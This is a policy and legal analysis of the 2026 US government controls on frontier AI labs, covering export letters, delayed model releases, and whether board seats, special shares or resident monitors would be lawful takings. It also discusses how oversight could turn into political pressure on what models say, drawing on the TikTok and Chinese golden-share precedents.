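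Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating and changing its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

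On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organizations. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

### OpenAI's "voluntary" delay

OpenAI received no such letter. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on June 24. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to sources, he warned Altman not to release it without approval.

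OpenAI released the model to about 20 organizations on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). On July 9 OpenAI released the model widely. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

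OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had just seen its main rival lose its best products overnight. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review scheme, because the threat of export controls backed it. In both cases, the government got a delay and product changes within about three weeks.

### Is using a model an export?

No court has decided whether the June 12 letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

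The department would have had difficulty arguing that remote use of Fable is an export. Giving a foreigner controlled source code or model weights can count as an export even inside the United States, but a customer who types a question into Fable sees only the answer. Mayer Brown notes that the department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

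The government's best reply is that a foreign lab can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because existing rules don't treat a finished program as source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and thinks some outputs, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

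The department's case is strongest inside the lab, where foreign employees may handle the weights. An "is informed" letter could bar Lab A's foreign researchers from its new model before any release, which could slow internal deployment. But Lab A's American staff could keep working on the model, and Rozenshtein warns that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix it.

A company that needs a licence may also accept changes to its management. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred American suppliers from selling to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE because it had broken export rules. The department lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to replace its board and accept ten years of oversight by compliance monitors the department chose. Lab A is American and has broken no export law, so officials would have a much weaker case for such terms.

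The administration did not ask for controls like these in 2026. Anthropic promised early access for government testers, prompt reports of serious flaws, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. These promises gave officials no board seat, veto or say over internal use. No statute backs them, so a later administration could ignore them and Anthropic could try to withdraw.

Critics objected to the method more than to the idea of review. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the method a "backdoor licensing regime", and report concerns that companies had no published criteria to follow and no way to appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

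### Limits on what a president can order

The main precedent on presidential power over private companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers but answered to the government. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the power to do this. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures in labour disputes and decided against it.

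Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order putting a director on Lab A's board would be in the second or third category, because Congress has written detailed rules for companies with foreign investors and hasn't extended them to companies without any.

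The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition some kinds of property, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow and didn't use it. That part of the act lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to take over a lab today would have less statutory support than Truman.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also bars an agency from setting up or acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. In 1998 Congress's auditors concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken this rule by having a private association create two corporations to run subsidy programs. So an agency couldn't safely take control of Lab A and use it to carry out public policy, even if the owners agreed. The act is a weaker obstacle to holding a single special share, or the 5% stake OpenAI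 reportedly offered, because neither would probably turn a lab into an agency. Officials would still need legal authority to hold the shares, and they would need money from Congress if they had to buy them.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerns procedure. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS halted the work, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell without showing it the evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that the government had taken away Ralls's property without due process. It said the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president decided. The court let the government keep classified evidence secret and did not question Obama's judgement that the wind farms were a security risk.

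The same principle would help Lab A if officials imposed controls on it without explanation. The June 12 letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. A court might let the government act first and explain later in an emergency, and it might not regard the chance to export as property. But a constitutional claim would matter more than usual, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court.

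### Which tools need an act of Congress?

The government would need new legislation to impose any of the four tools on an unwilling Lab A, but existing law comes closer to authorizing some of them than others.

Of these controls, the resident monitor comes closest to having a legal basis already. Officials could demand records under the Defense Production Act and bargain for a monitor's access through a contract or an export licence. They would need a new statute for a permanent right to enter, see internal deployments and return without the lab's permission.

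A contract could require a lab to have a security committee, and so could FOCI rules if the lab held a clearance and had a foreign investor with enough influence. Otherwise, Congress would have to require the committee and expand its job to cover safety as well as protecting secrets.

A designated director raises another problem, because shareholders normally choose the board. They could agree to elect the government's candidate, but a serving official who took the seat would generally have to stay out of government decisions affecting the lab's finances unless ethics officials waived the conflict. Requiring the director's consent, or creating a special share with vetoes, would go further. A lab's owners could voluntarily put either in the charter. Officials had authority under section 721 when they obtained the special share in US Steel, but they would have no equivalent authority over Lab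 A.

A statute would settle who has the power to impose these controls, but Lab A's owners might still be able to claim compensation under the Takings Clause.

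## When would a mandated board seat or special share be a taking of property?

Even if Congress clearly authorized a public director or a special share, the owners of Lab A might be able to claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. An owner therefore usually has to let the government act and then sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims.

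How much the government would owe the owners depends mostly on how a court classifies the board seat or special share. Courts apply a strict rule when the government takes property for itself and a lenient one when it limits what owners may do with their property. They use a separate test when officials demand something in return for a permit.

### Taking property and limiting its use

The government must pay whenever it takes property for itself or someone else, however small the piece. *Loretto* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to let cable companies attach equipment to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that installing some cables and boxes on one building was a taking, although the state considered one dollar to be fair payment in most cases.

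The rule covers personal property as well as land. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Court found a taking even though the growers were entitled to any profit left after the government sold the raisins. Officials could have limited how many raisins the growers produced without automatically owing them anything, according to Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015).

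The right to keep people out is also property. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a taking, and that the limited hours affected only how much compensation the growers were owed.

The government is much less likely to owe compensation when it only limits how owners use their property. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court found no taking when New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. Courts still weigh the three factors the Court considered: the rule's economic impact, how far it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. If a rule destroys all economic use of land, courts normally find a taking without weighing these factors.

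Two wartime cases about mines show how much the classification can matter. In 1943 the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike and made the managers its agents. The Supreme Court later found a taking and upheld an award of about $2,200 for the extra losses this caused. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The gold mine owners lost far more but got nothing, because the government had only stopped them from using their property.

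A veto over Lab A's new model could resemble either case. If a statute forbids Lab A from using a very capable model without the Commerce Secretary's consent, the veto is a limit on use, like the gold order. If the statute makes Lab A issue the Secretary a special share with the same veto, the owners can argue that the government has acquired part of the company. The Secretary's power is the same either way, so a court might look past the form. But the share gives the owners an extra argument, so a careful drafter would put the veto in the statute.

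Suppose the veto cuts Lab A's value by 2%, or $8 billion. If a court treats the veto as an appropriation, the government may owe the full $8 billion. Under the *Penn Central* test, it would probably owe nothing, because the Supreme Court has treated even a 75% fall in the value of land as not enough by itself to establish a taking.

The other *Penn Central* factors are less one-sided. Lab A's investors bought their shares without a government veto attached, but leaders of the industry have publicly asked for federal oversight, so the investors should have expected some. The government would have a stronger case if the veto applied to every frontier lab and covered only dangerous activities. A veto on Lab A alone would look more like a seizure.

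### Who owns control of a company?

An owner can claim compensation only for property, and it isn't obvious that control of a company is property in its own right. Morris (2014), in *When a Bailout Is a Taking*, notes that economic value alone doesn't make something property. Courts look for features such as the ability to sell it and to exclude others from it.

Shares clearly count as property that can be taken, even though they aren't physical objects. In 1980, the Supreme Court found a taking when a Florida county kept the interest on private money deposited with a court. If the government took existing shares from Lab A's investors, each investor would lose property.

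A designated director is harder to classify. If the government fills one of nine seats, the shareholders still own every share, but their votes now choose only eight directors. They can argue that the right to choose the board accounts for much of a voting share's value, and that buyers pay extra for a controlling block. The government can answer that nobody can sell a board seat separately from the shares, and that legislatures have always set rules about who may sit on boards. Since 2002, for example, federal law has required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors. The government's answer is stronger if the company chooses the director and officials only approve the choice than if the director takes orders from an agency, because in the second case the government effectively holds the seat.

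A veto over a model takes something from the company, which owns the model and can no longer use it freely. Shareholders lose only because the company is worth less. That difference decided the largest recent lawsuit over a government stake in a private company.

### AIG's shareholders

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was days from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan, on condition that the government receive 79.9% of the company's equity. AIG's directors accepted with one dissent. The government later sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

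Starr International, a major shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued on behalf of itself and other investors. The Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the equity. The demand was therefore an illegal exaction, meaning the government took something without authority, whereas a taking is an authorized act for which it must pay. The judge awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan.

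On appeal, the shareholders lost even the ruling that the government had acted illegally. The Federal Circuit decided in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) that the claim over the equity belonged to AIG, whose board had already refused to sue. Starr argued that the deal was the same as seizing four of every five shares its investors held. The judges disagreed, because AIG had issued new shares, which reduced every existing share's value and voting power equally. In March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

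The Law & Liberty essay *From Kelo to Starr* objects that, under this decision, the government could unlawfully strip shareholders of ownership and control as long as it left them holding their shares. The objection has force for investors, but the decision didn't permit the government to take equity for free. The judges never decided whether the deal was a taking, and AIG itself could have brought the claim.

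Lab A's board would therefore decide whether to challenge a special share. The directors might hesitate to sue a government that also controls the company's export licences and buys its products. A shareholder can normally bring the company's claim only by showing that the board wrongly refused to sue or couldn't judge the matter impartially. The more influence the government has over the board, the more easily a shareholder could show that the board couldn't be impartial.

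### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had even more to lose. In 2008 Congress created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, with the power to take over the two companies. The agency took them over that September, with their boards' consent. The Treasury promised them money in exchange for preferred shares that paid a fixed dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock at a very low price.

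In 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with the "net worth sweep." Every quarter, each company had to pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a small reserve, so nothing was left for other shareholders. Investors later claimed that the Treasury had received over $133 billion more than it would have under the old terms.

The shareholders' takings claims failed. In *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2022, reproduced on FindLaw), the court followed the AIG case and held that the loss belonged to the companies. It also rejected a claim made on the companies' behalf, reasoning that a company the government may lawfully take over has no right to keep the government out, and so has no property interest on which to base a claim. Other shareholders also lost in the Federal Circuit in *Fisher v. United States* (2025).

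Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began as parts of the federal government, and in their cases the courts were following older rulings about banks, which regulators have long been able to seize. Lab A has no such history. Applying the same reasoning to it would be alarming, because Congress could then pass a law letting officials take over labs and say that the labs had no right to exclude them. In *Cedar Point*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older warning that a state can't turn private property into public property just by declaring it so. A new law would have more effect on people who invested after it passed, because they would know the terms.

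The mortgage companies' investors did eventually win damages under contract law. In 2023 a jury found that the agency had broken a duty of fair dealing implied in the terms of their shares, and awarded them $612.4 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in July 2026, by which time interest had raised it to $812 million, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026). The same court refused some investors' request for $48 billion in restitution. After a decade of litigation, the investors had won less than 1% of what they said the government had gained.

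### Conditions on a licence

Congress could require a licence to train or use very capable models and make a monitor or a veto a condition of the licence, rather than demanding either outright. The Supreme Court set limits on such conditions in cases about land.

In *Nollan* (1987), California officials would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they gave the public a path across their property. The Court held that the condition must have an essential nexus to the harm that would have justified refusing the permit. *Dolan* (1994) added that the burden must be roughly proportional to the effects of the owner's project. *Koontz* (2013) applied both requirements to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the owner won't agree. *Sheetz* (2024), about a $23,420 traffic fee for a house in California, held that a condition isn't exempt from these requirements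 just because a legislature imposed it.

It isn't settled whether the test covers a lab licence. Morris found that courts had used it only for land, and the claims court declined to extend it to the government's loan to AIG. But in *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court used the same two requirements to explain why inspections of pesticide makers, drug companies and nuclear materials aren't takings. Congress would be prudent to write a law that meets both requirements.

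A resident monitor with access to safety records passes the test easily, because the monitor looks for the danger that justifies the licence. A security committee that must approve risky internal use also passes. A designated director is harder to justify, because an ordinary director also votes on mergers, salaries and office leases. Congress could solve this by limiting the director's vote to safety and security.

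Each veto in a special share would have to be justified separately. A veto over copying the weights of a dangerous model is closely connected to catastrophic risk, but a veto over moving the headquarters, like the one in US Steel, is not. A demand for half of the shares would almost certainly fail, because a claim to half of Lab A's profits has nothing to do with whether its model is safe.

Labs could also argue that a licence isn't a benefit. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers gave up raisins in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court rejected this, according to Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015), because selling produce across state lines isn't a benefit that officials may withhold until people give up constitutional rights. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished raisins, which he called a healthy snack, from dangerous pesticides. Lab A would say that running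 software on its own computers is as ordinary as selling fruit, and the government would say that a model able to help build a biological weapon is more like a pesticide. The government's argument should get stronger as evidence of danger accumulates, and would be weakest for a law that covered every AI company regardless of risk.

### Monitors and model secrets

Without an exception, *Cedar Point* would suggest that requiring a lab to admit resident monitors is a taking, since they would be in the building far longer than the three hours a day at issue in that case. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling threatened inspections of everything from food to preschools. The majority answered that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when access is a reasonable condition of a permit, licence or registration.

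In *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, Sachs (2022) reads the exception more broadly, to include access that the government mandates to avoid a risk to the public. If he is right, a monitor might not need a licensing scheme. A licence would still be legally safer, since most of the Court's examples involve one.

A permanent government office for the monitor inside Lab A could also raise a small takings problem. It would resemble the cable boxes in *Loretto*, and a court might not regard it as necessary for an inspection. The government could avoid the argument by paying rent.

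The lab's secrets are worth much more than its office. Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author. Labs therefore rely on trade secret law, which stops protecting a secret once it becomes public. For this reason, Musser expects AI companies to be unusually likely to bring takings claims (*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, 2026).

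The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data, and the agency could use one company's data when judging a rival's product. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the result depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy, so disclosing data submitted in those years, or using them to help a rival, could be a taking. Before 1972 there was no such guarantee. After 1978 the law set out how the agency would use the data, and the Court said that knowingly submitting data on those terms in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking".

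A monitor who reads Lab A's secrets and keeps them confidential leaves most of their value intact. The risk of a takings claim rises if the monitor publishes them or CAISI uses one lab's methods to improve another's. Congress should therefore specify in advance what monitors may disclose and to whom. A vague promise of confidentiality could be worse for the government than none, because the lab could later argue that it relied on the promise.

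Companies have already sued over public disclosure laws. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients in their products. One judge in the majority thought that disclosure destroyed the whole value of a secret, while the other applied the *Penn Central* factors. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that publishing such general information threatened any secret, and xAI appealed.

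Musser suggests sending disputes about payment to arbitration first, as the pesticide law did. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies no compensation, and a court struck down its whole statute as a result. If the law provided for arbitration, a court would be more likely to leave it in force and let the lab argue over how much it is owed. The government might also avoid paying by showing that it acted in an emergency or to protect public health, though Musser thinks only litigation can settle how far those exceptions extend to AI.

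### Is half of the stock a tax?

The Sanders bill's demand for half of each company's shares is the proposal most vulnerable to a takings challenge. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, law professor Ilya Somin argues that stock is private property, so taking half of it is as much a taking as seizing half of someone's house. Sanders calls the measure a one-time tax, but Somin thinks the name is irrelevant because the plan's declared purpose is to gain control. If the name were enough, he says, the government could seize a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights.

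The best reply relies on Congress's power to tax. The Supreme Court said in *Koontz* that taxes aren't takings, and since 1916 it has recognized a possible exception only for a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. The federal estate tax takes up to 40% of the largest fortunes, and courts don't require the government to pay compensation. Supporters of the bill can fairly ask why 50% of a company's stock should be different, especially since Somin admits that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear.

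Unlike Lab A, an estate can pay its tax in cash and choose which assets to sell to raise it. Sanders wants shares in particular because they carry votes, much as the raisin program required raisins in particular. Congress could instead let Lab A pay $200 billion in cash or hand over nonvoting shares. Either change would make the levy look more like a tax but would also remove or weaken the control Sanders wants. Somin therefore has the better argument against the bill as written.

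He is less precise about whose property the government would take. The companies would issue new shares, as AIG did, so under the *Starr* decision the claim would probably belong to each company and not to its investors. Each company would still have a strong claim, because it would be giving up half its equity without compensation.

Calling the levy a tax creates another constitutional problem. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on a few companies based mostly in California. Sanders describes his levy as a tax on AI activity, perhaps to avoid this rule, which doesn't apply to taxes on activities.

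If Somin is right, the government would have to pay Lab A about $200 billion for shares it had meant to get free, which would defeat the bill's purpose. A court might instead strike the levy down, since it makes little sense to collect something and then pay back its full value. Four Supreme Court justices reasoned this way in 1998 about a law that made coal companies pay for retired miners' health care.

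### Putting a price on a veto

Compensation for a taking is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking, and the government may subtract any benefit to the part the owner keeps, according to Midpage's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). If a court decided that Lab A's special share was a taking, it would base compensation on what Lab A lost, even if the veto was worth nothing to the government.

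The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare the company's value just before and after it issues the special share. If Lab A's value falls from $400 billion to $392 billion, the loss is $8 billion. For a publicly traded company, experts could look at how the share price moved when the news broke and subtract the movement of similar companies' shares. Lab A has no daily share price, so experts would have to rely on private share sales or on what investors offered in the next funding round.

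They could also estimate the loss by considering how officials might use the veto. If there is a 10% chance that the Secretary will block a model and cost the company $80 billion, the expected loss is again $8 billion. Lab A would be entitled to that amount even if no Secretary ever used the veto, because the court values the property as of the day the government took it.

The government would try to reduce the award. If the oversight reassured Lab A's customers and added $2 billion to its value, the award might fall to $6 billion. The government could also argue that Congress might have imposed most of the same limits by ordinary regulation without paying compensation. If those limits alone would have cost Lab A $7 billion, the special share caused only $1 billion of further loss. That seems a reasonable way to value the share, though there is no close precedent.

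Estimates can be far apart, as they were in the AIG case. According to Mintz (2017), Starr asked for the market value of the equity, which it put at between $24.5 billion and $35.4 billion. Failing that, it wanted at least the $18.3 billion it said the government made from selling the equity, but the trial judge put the figure at zero. Lab A isn't facing bankruptcy, so the government couldn't argue that the lab's shares would have been worthless anyway.

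A lab could sometimes use the Takings Clause as a defence, without suing for money. When the government fined the Hornes for keeping their raisins, the Supreme Court cancelled the fine. Lab A could raise the same defence if the government fined it for refusing to issue the share.

### From least to most exposed

The table ranks the tools by the risk that the government would have to pay a large sum if Congress imposed them on a healthy lab without its consent.

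| Tool | The lab's strongest claim | The government's best answer | Risk of a large bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security committee whose members the lab nominates | Officials control part of the board | The power stays inside the company, and the law only regulates how it is used | Low |
| Resident monitor | Permanent entry, and loss of secrets | A licence condition for safety inspections, with confidentiality | Low, unless secrets leak |
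| Designated director | Shareholders lose a seat they used to fill | One vote in nine changes little and is worth little | Low to moderate |
| Special share | The government acquires a lasting veto for itself | It limits only dangerous uses, as a statute could | Moderate, and higher for vetoes unrelated to safety |
| Half of all shares | Outright appropriation of votes and profits | It is a tax | Very high |

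The ranking of these measures by takings risk could change with the details. A committee that had to approve every product would be more exposed to a takings claim than a special share that only blocked the sale of weights. A monitor is more likely than a director to fall under the strict rule for physical entry if the inspection exception doesn't apply, but the compensation for entry alone would be small.

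### When a lab agrees

A company that gives up property voluntarily has no takings claim, so consent would remove most of this risk. Lab A could put a special share in its charter in return for a contract or protection from certain lawsuits. If the charter change needed a shareholder vote, the majority could bind investors who opposed it. After *Starr*, those investors would probably have to sue their own directors in a Delaware court instead of suing the government.

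A company's consent is a weaker defense against a takings claim when the company had little choice. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* argues that the government's stake in Intel was a taking even though the company agreed to it. Officials paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion. The money came from grants and other funds that Intel had already received or expected. President Trump had also publicly attacked Intel's chief executive. Techdirt makes the same complaint about the special share in US Steel.

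The Intel example is the stronger of the two, because a company gains nothing when officials offer it money they already owe. But officials did not already owe Intel all of the money, and its board may have valued the government's support. US Steel and its buyer, by contrast, received permission for a deal that a president had blocked. Even Somin, who opposes such arrangements, considers stakes obtained through pressure "less obviously unconstitutional" than outright confiscation.

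Courts haven't settled how much pressure the government may put on a company. In the AIG case, the Federal Circuit assumed that the government had enough leverage to dictate the terms of the loan, but held that this leverage didn't give the government control of the company. The court didn't decide whether officials had used the loan to force AIG to give up a constitutional right.

The permit cases suggest asking whether a condition is related to what the government is granting or withholding. If officials let Lab A use a risky model on condition that it accept a monitor, the condition addresses the risk. But a demand for a special share before officials will pay for work Lab A has already finished has nothing to do with the payment. An offer to lift export restrictions in return for a board seat would fall somewhere in between, and a court would want to know whether the restrictions were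 lawful.

Lab A should also get the terms in writing. Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recovered money only because their shares carried contractual rights. A written agreement could limit the special share to four named vetoes, forbid adding more without fresh consent, and set the compensation owed if the government broke the agreement.

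## Could security oversight become political control of what models say?

A written agreement can limit a special share to four vetoes, but it can't easily control what an official says to managers who are waiting for consent. An official who can delay a model could get managers to change its answers about an election, a war or the president's record, without giving an order.

### How the pressure would work

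Suppose Lab A needs the Commerce Secretary's consent to release a new model. While the application is pending, one of her aides phones with routine questions about cyber tests. He also mentions that the White House has noticed Lab A's current model telling people the president's tariffs raised prices. He doesn't ask for anything. The last consent took eight days, and this one takes 29. In her letter, the Secretary says the delay was due to a further security review, which may be true.

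Lab A's managers now have to guess whether another unwelcome answer will cause another delay. If each day of delay costs $50 million, the extra three weeks cost about $1 billion. Even a 5% chance of another three-week delay is an expected loss of about $50 million. Softening the answer costs almost nothing, so managers who care only about money will soften it.

The quickest way to change what the model says is to edit its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. The managers could also change which news sources the model searches. For a deeper change, they could revise the written guide that people or other models use to score sample answers during training, since the lab trains the model to give answers that score well. If the guide favours caution about the government, the model may also become more cautious about courts, wars and health policy, which the aide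 never mentioned.

If the next consent arrives in nine days, the managers will conclude that the change worked, whether or not it did. New employees will then use the guide without knowing about the phone call. Control over appointments can have a similar effect. If the government replaces a designated director who defended the model's answers, the next director will probably be more careful.

A special share gives officials the most leverage if it covers releases or internal use, because the lab then needs their consent for every important model. A director whose consent the lab needs would have similar leverage, especially if an agency could replace that director at will. One vote in nine gives an official little leverage. A security committee falls in between, since an official would have to influence several members.

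A resident monitor could make someone else's veto much more useful for political purposes, even though the monitor can't delay anything. Monitors who read system prompts, scoring guides and staff messages would know exactly which sentence to complain about and whether the lab had since changed it.

### Why it would be hard to prove

Researchers could probably detect a change in the answers. Suppose they ask the old and new versions of Lab A's model about tariffs 1,000 times each, and the share of critical answers falls from 62% to 48%. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

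They still wouldn't know why the answers had changed. Lab A might have corrected a real bias, or changed the answers by accident while training the model to be more concise. Its managers would have a reason to keep quiet about the phone call, because a public complaint might delay the next model too. The official could point to a security review and say the details were classified.

Researchers had a similar problem with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) reported that it was hard to tell whether the Chinese government had any special control over the app, partly because American law requires so little disclosure from technology companies about how they rank and remove posts.

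### What has happened so far

No public evidence shows that an American official has used a seat, a veto or a monitor inside an AI lab to change a model's answers. The table lists the closest cases, starting with those that involve controls inside a company.

| Case | Established | Alleged | Only possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's draft security agreement | American agencies negotiated powers over its managers, code and moderation | The agencies could have blocked changes to moderation policies | Officials suppressing videos they disliked |
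| Chinese special shares | State bodies took 1% stakes in units of internet companies | The regulator bought one stake to tighten control over content | The same tool having the same effect in America |
| The "woke AI" order | Federal buyers must ask for ideologically neutral models | The order's idea of neutrality favours the administration | Labs changing the models everyone uses |
| CAISSI's independence | The centre stopped publishing its test reports | Staff were asked to report informally to the White House | Officials altering findings, or trading approval for friendlier answers |
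| Attacks on evaluators | Critics singled some out for their associations | Those ties make their work unreliable | Officials choosing evaluators by their politics |

### The TikTok draft

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, spent years negotiating a national security agreement with CFIUS. The draft of August 2022, reproduced in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), would have created a separate American subsidiary to protect users' data. Government agencies could have objected to the subsidiary's senior managers before it appointed them, and could have extended this check to any other employee. The subsidiary's chair would also have sat on the board of TikTok's American company, with a duty to put American national security, "as determined by" the agencies, ahead of the company's interests.

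The draft covered content as well as data. A security committee would approve the playbook for human moderators. Oracle, the American company hosting the app, would check that the recommendation software matched its documentation and that moderation followed TikTok's published policies. If ByteDance refused to change its code and Oracle saw no other way to ensure compliance with the agreement, Oracle could suspend the app after two to four days' notice, though a majority of the security committee could prevent this. Baker-White (2023) reported in Forbes that a draft from the same summer also let the agencies block changes to the app's moderation policies.

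Ama Adams, a CFIUS lawyer, thought inspections and an outside monitor were fairly typical of such agreements. But she had never seen language go so far in "setting up a structure that has allegiance to the United States", according to her firm, Ropes & Gray (2023).

The negotiators saw the danger of censorship. ByteDance's lawyers told CFIUS that they had added wording to stop the government from demanding changes to the algorithm just because it recommended content officials disliked. Under the draft, an outside council of content experts could only give advice, and a finding that the software had broken its rules couldn't rest solely on which videos people saw. These protections were sensible, but they applied to formal findings and demands. They would have done little to prevent informal pressure, such as an aide's remark to a manager who needed the agencies' approval to keep her job.

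The agreement never took effect, so nobody knows how officials would have used it. According to TikTok, a Treasury official told the company in March 2023 that senior officials considered the draft insufficient and wanted ByteDance to sell (Fortune, 2024). Under the deal that followed in 2025, new investors would reportedly oversee the algorithm, and the White House said national security and cybersecurity experts would sit on the board (Brookings). Soon after the deal closed in January 2026, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of President Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, which users could not verify themselves, and California's governor announced a review.

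### Special shares in China

China has gone further by taking "special management shares" in media companies. NZ Herald reports that these shares have been a common way to influence private news and content companies since 2015. In 2016, the country's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times (2023).

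Two of the best-known stakes are in ByteDance and Alibaba. A company belonging to three state bodies owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing that holds some of the licences for the apps Douyin and Toutiao. A source told NDTV that the stake came with a board seat. In January 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the purchase said it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

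Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance for its article *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the Chinese government's stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had let it appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a more direct say over content. The Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) reports the scholar Angela Xiao Wu's finding that many platforms gave the state some decision-making powers because they needed access to news data. A lab that accepted a special share in exchange for an export licence would be making a similar bargain.

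These cases suggest that a government doesn't need a large financial stake to influence content, but they are weaker evidence about what a special share would do in the United States. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance stake as part of a wider effort to oversee all social media and news. Chinese regulators can order a platform to delete posts whether or not the state owns a share, and the platform can't count on an independent court to stop them. The rights the government gained in many of the deals are also unclear. The shares may have made existing censorship easier without adding much to the state's power.

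China also reviews AI models before the public can use them. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that Chinese registration rules grew from a light requirement into a licensing system that enforces "core socialist values", and that an American review could change in the same way. Officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask a lab to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

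China is a poor example of this kind of drift, because its 2023 rules on generative AI openly required those values from the start. Loesel's point about incentives doesn't depend on China, though. A lab that can't earn money from a model until officials approve it has a strong reason to give them what they want.

### The "woke AI" order

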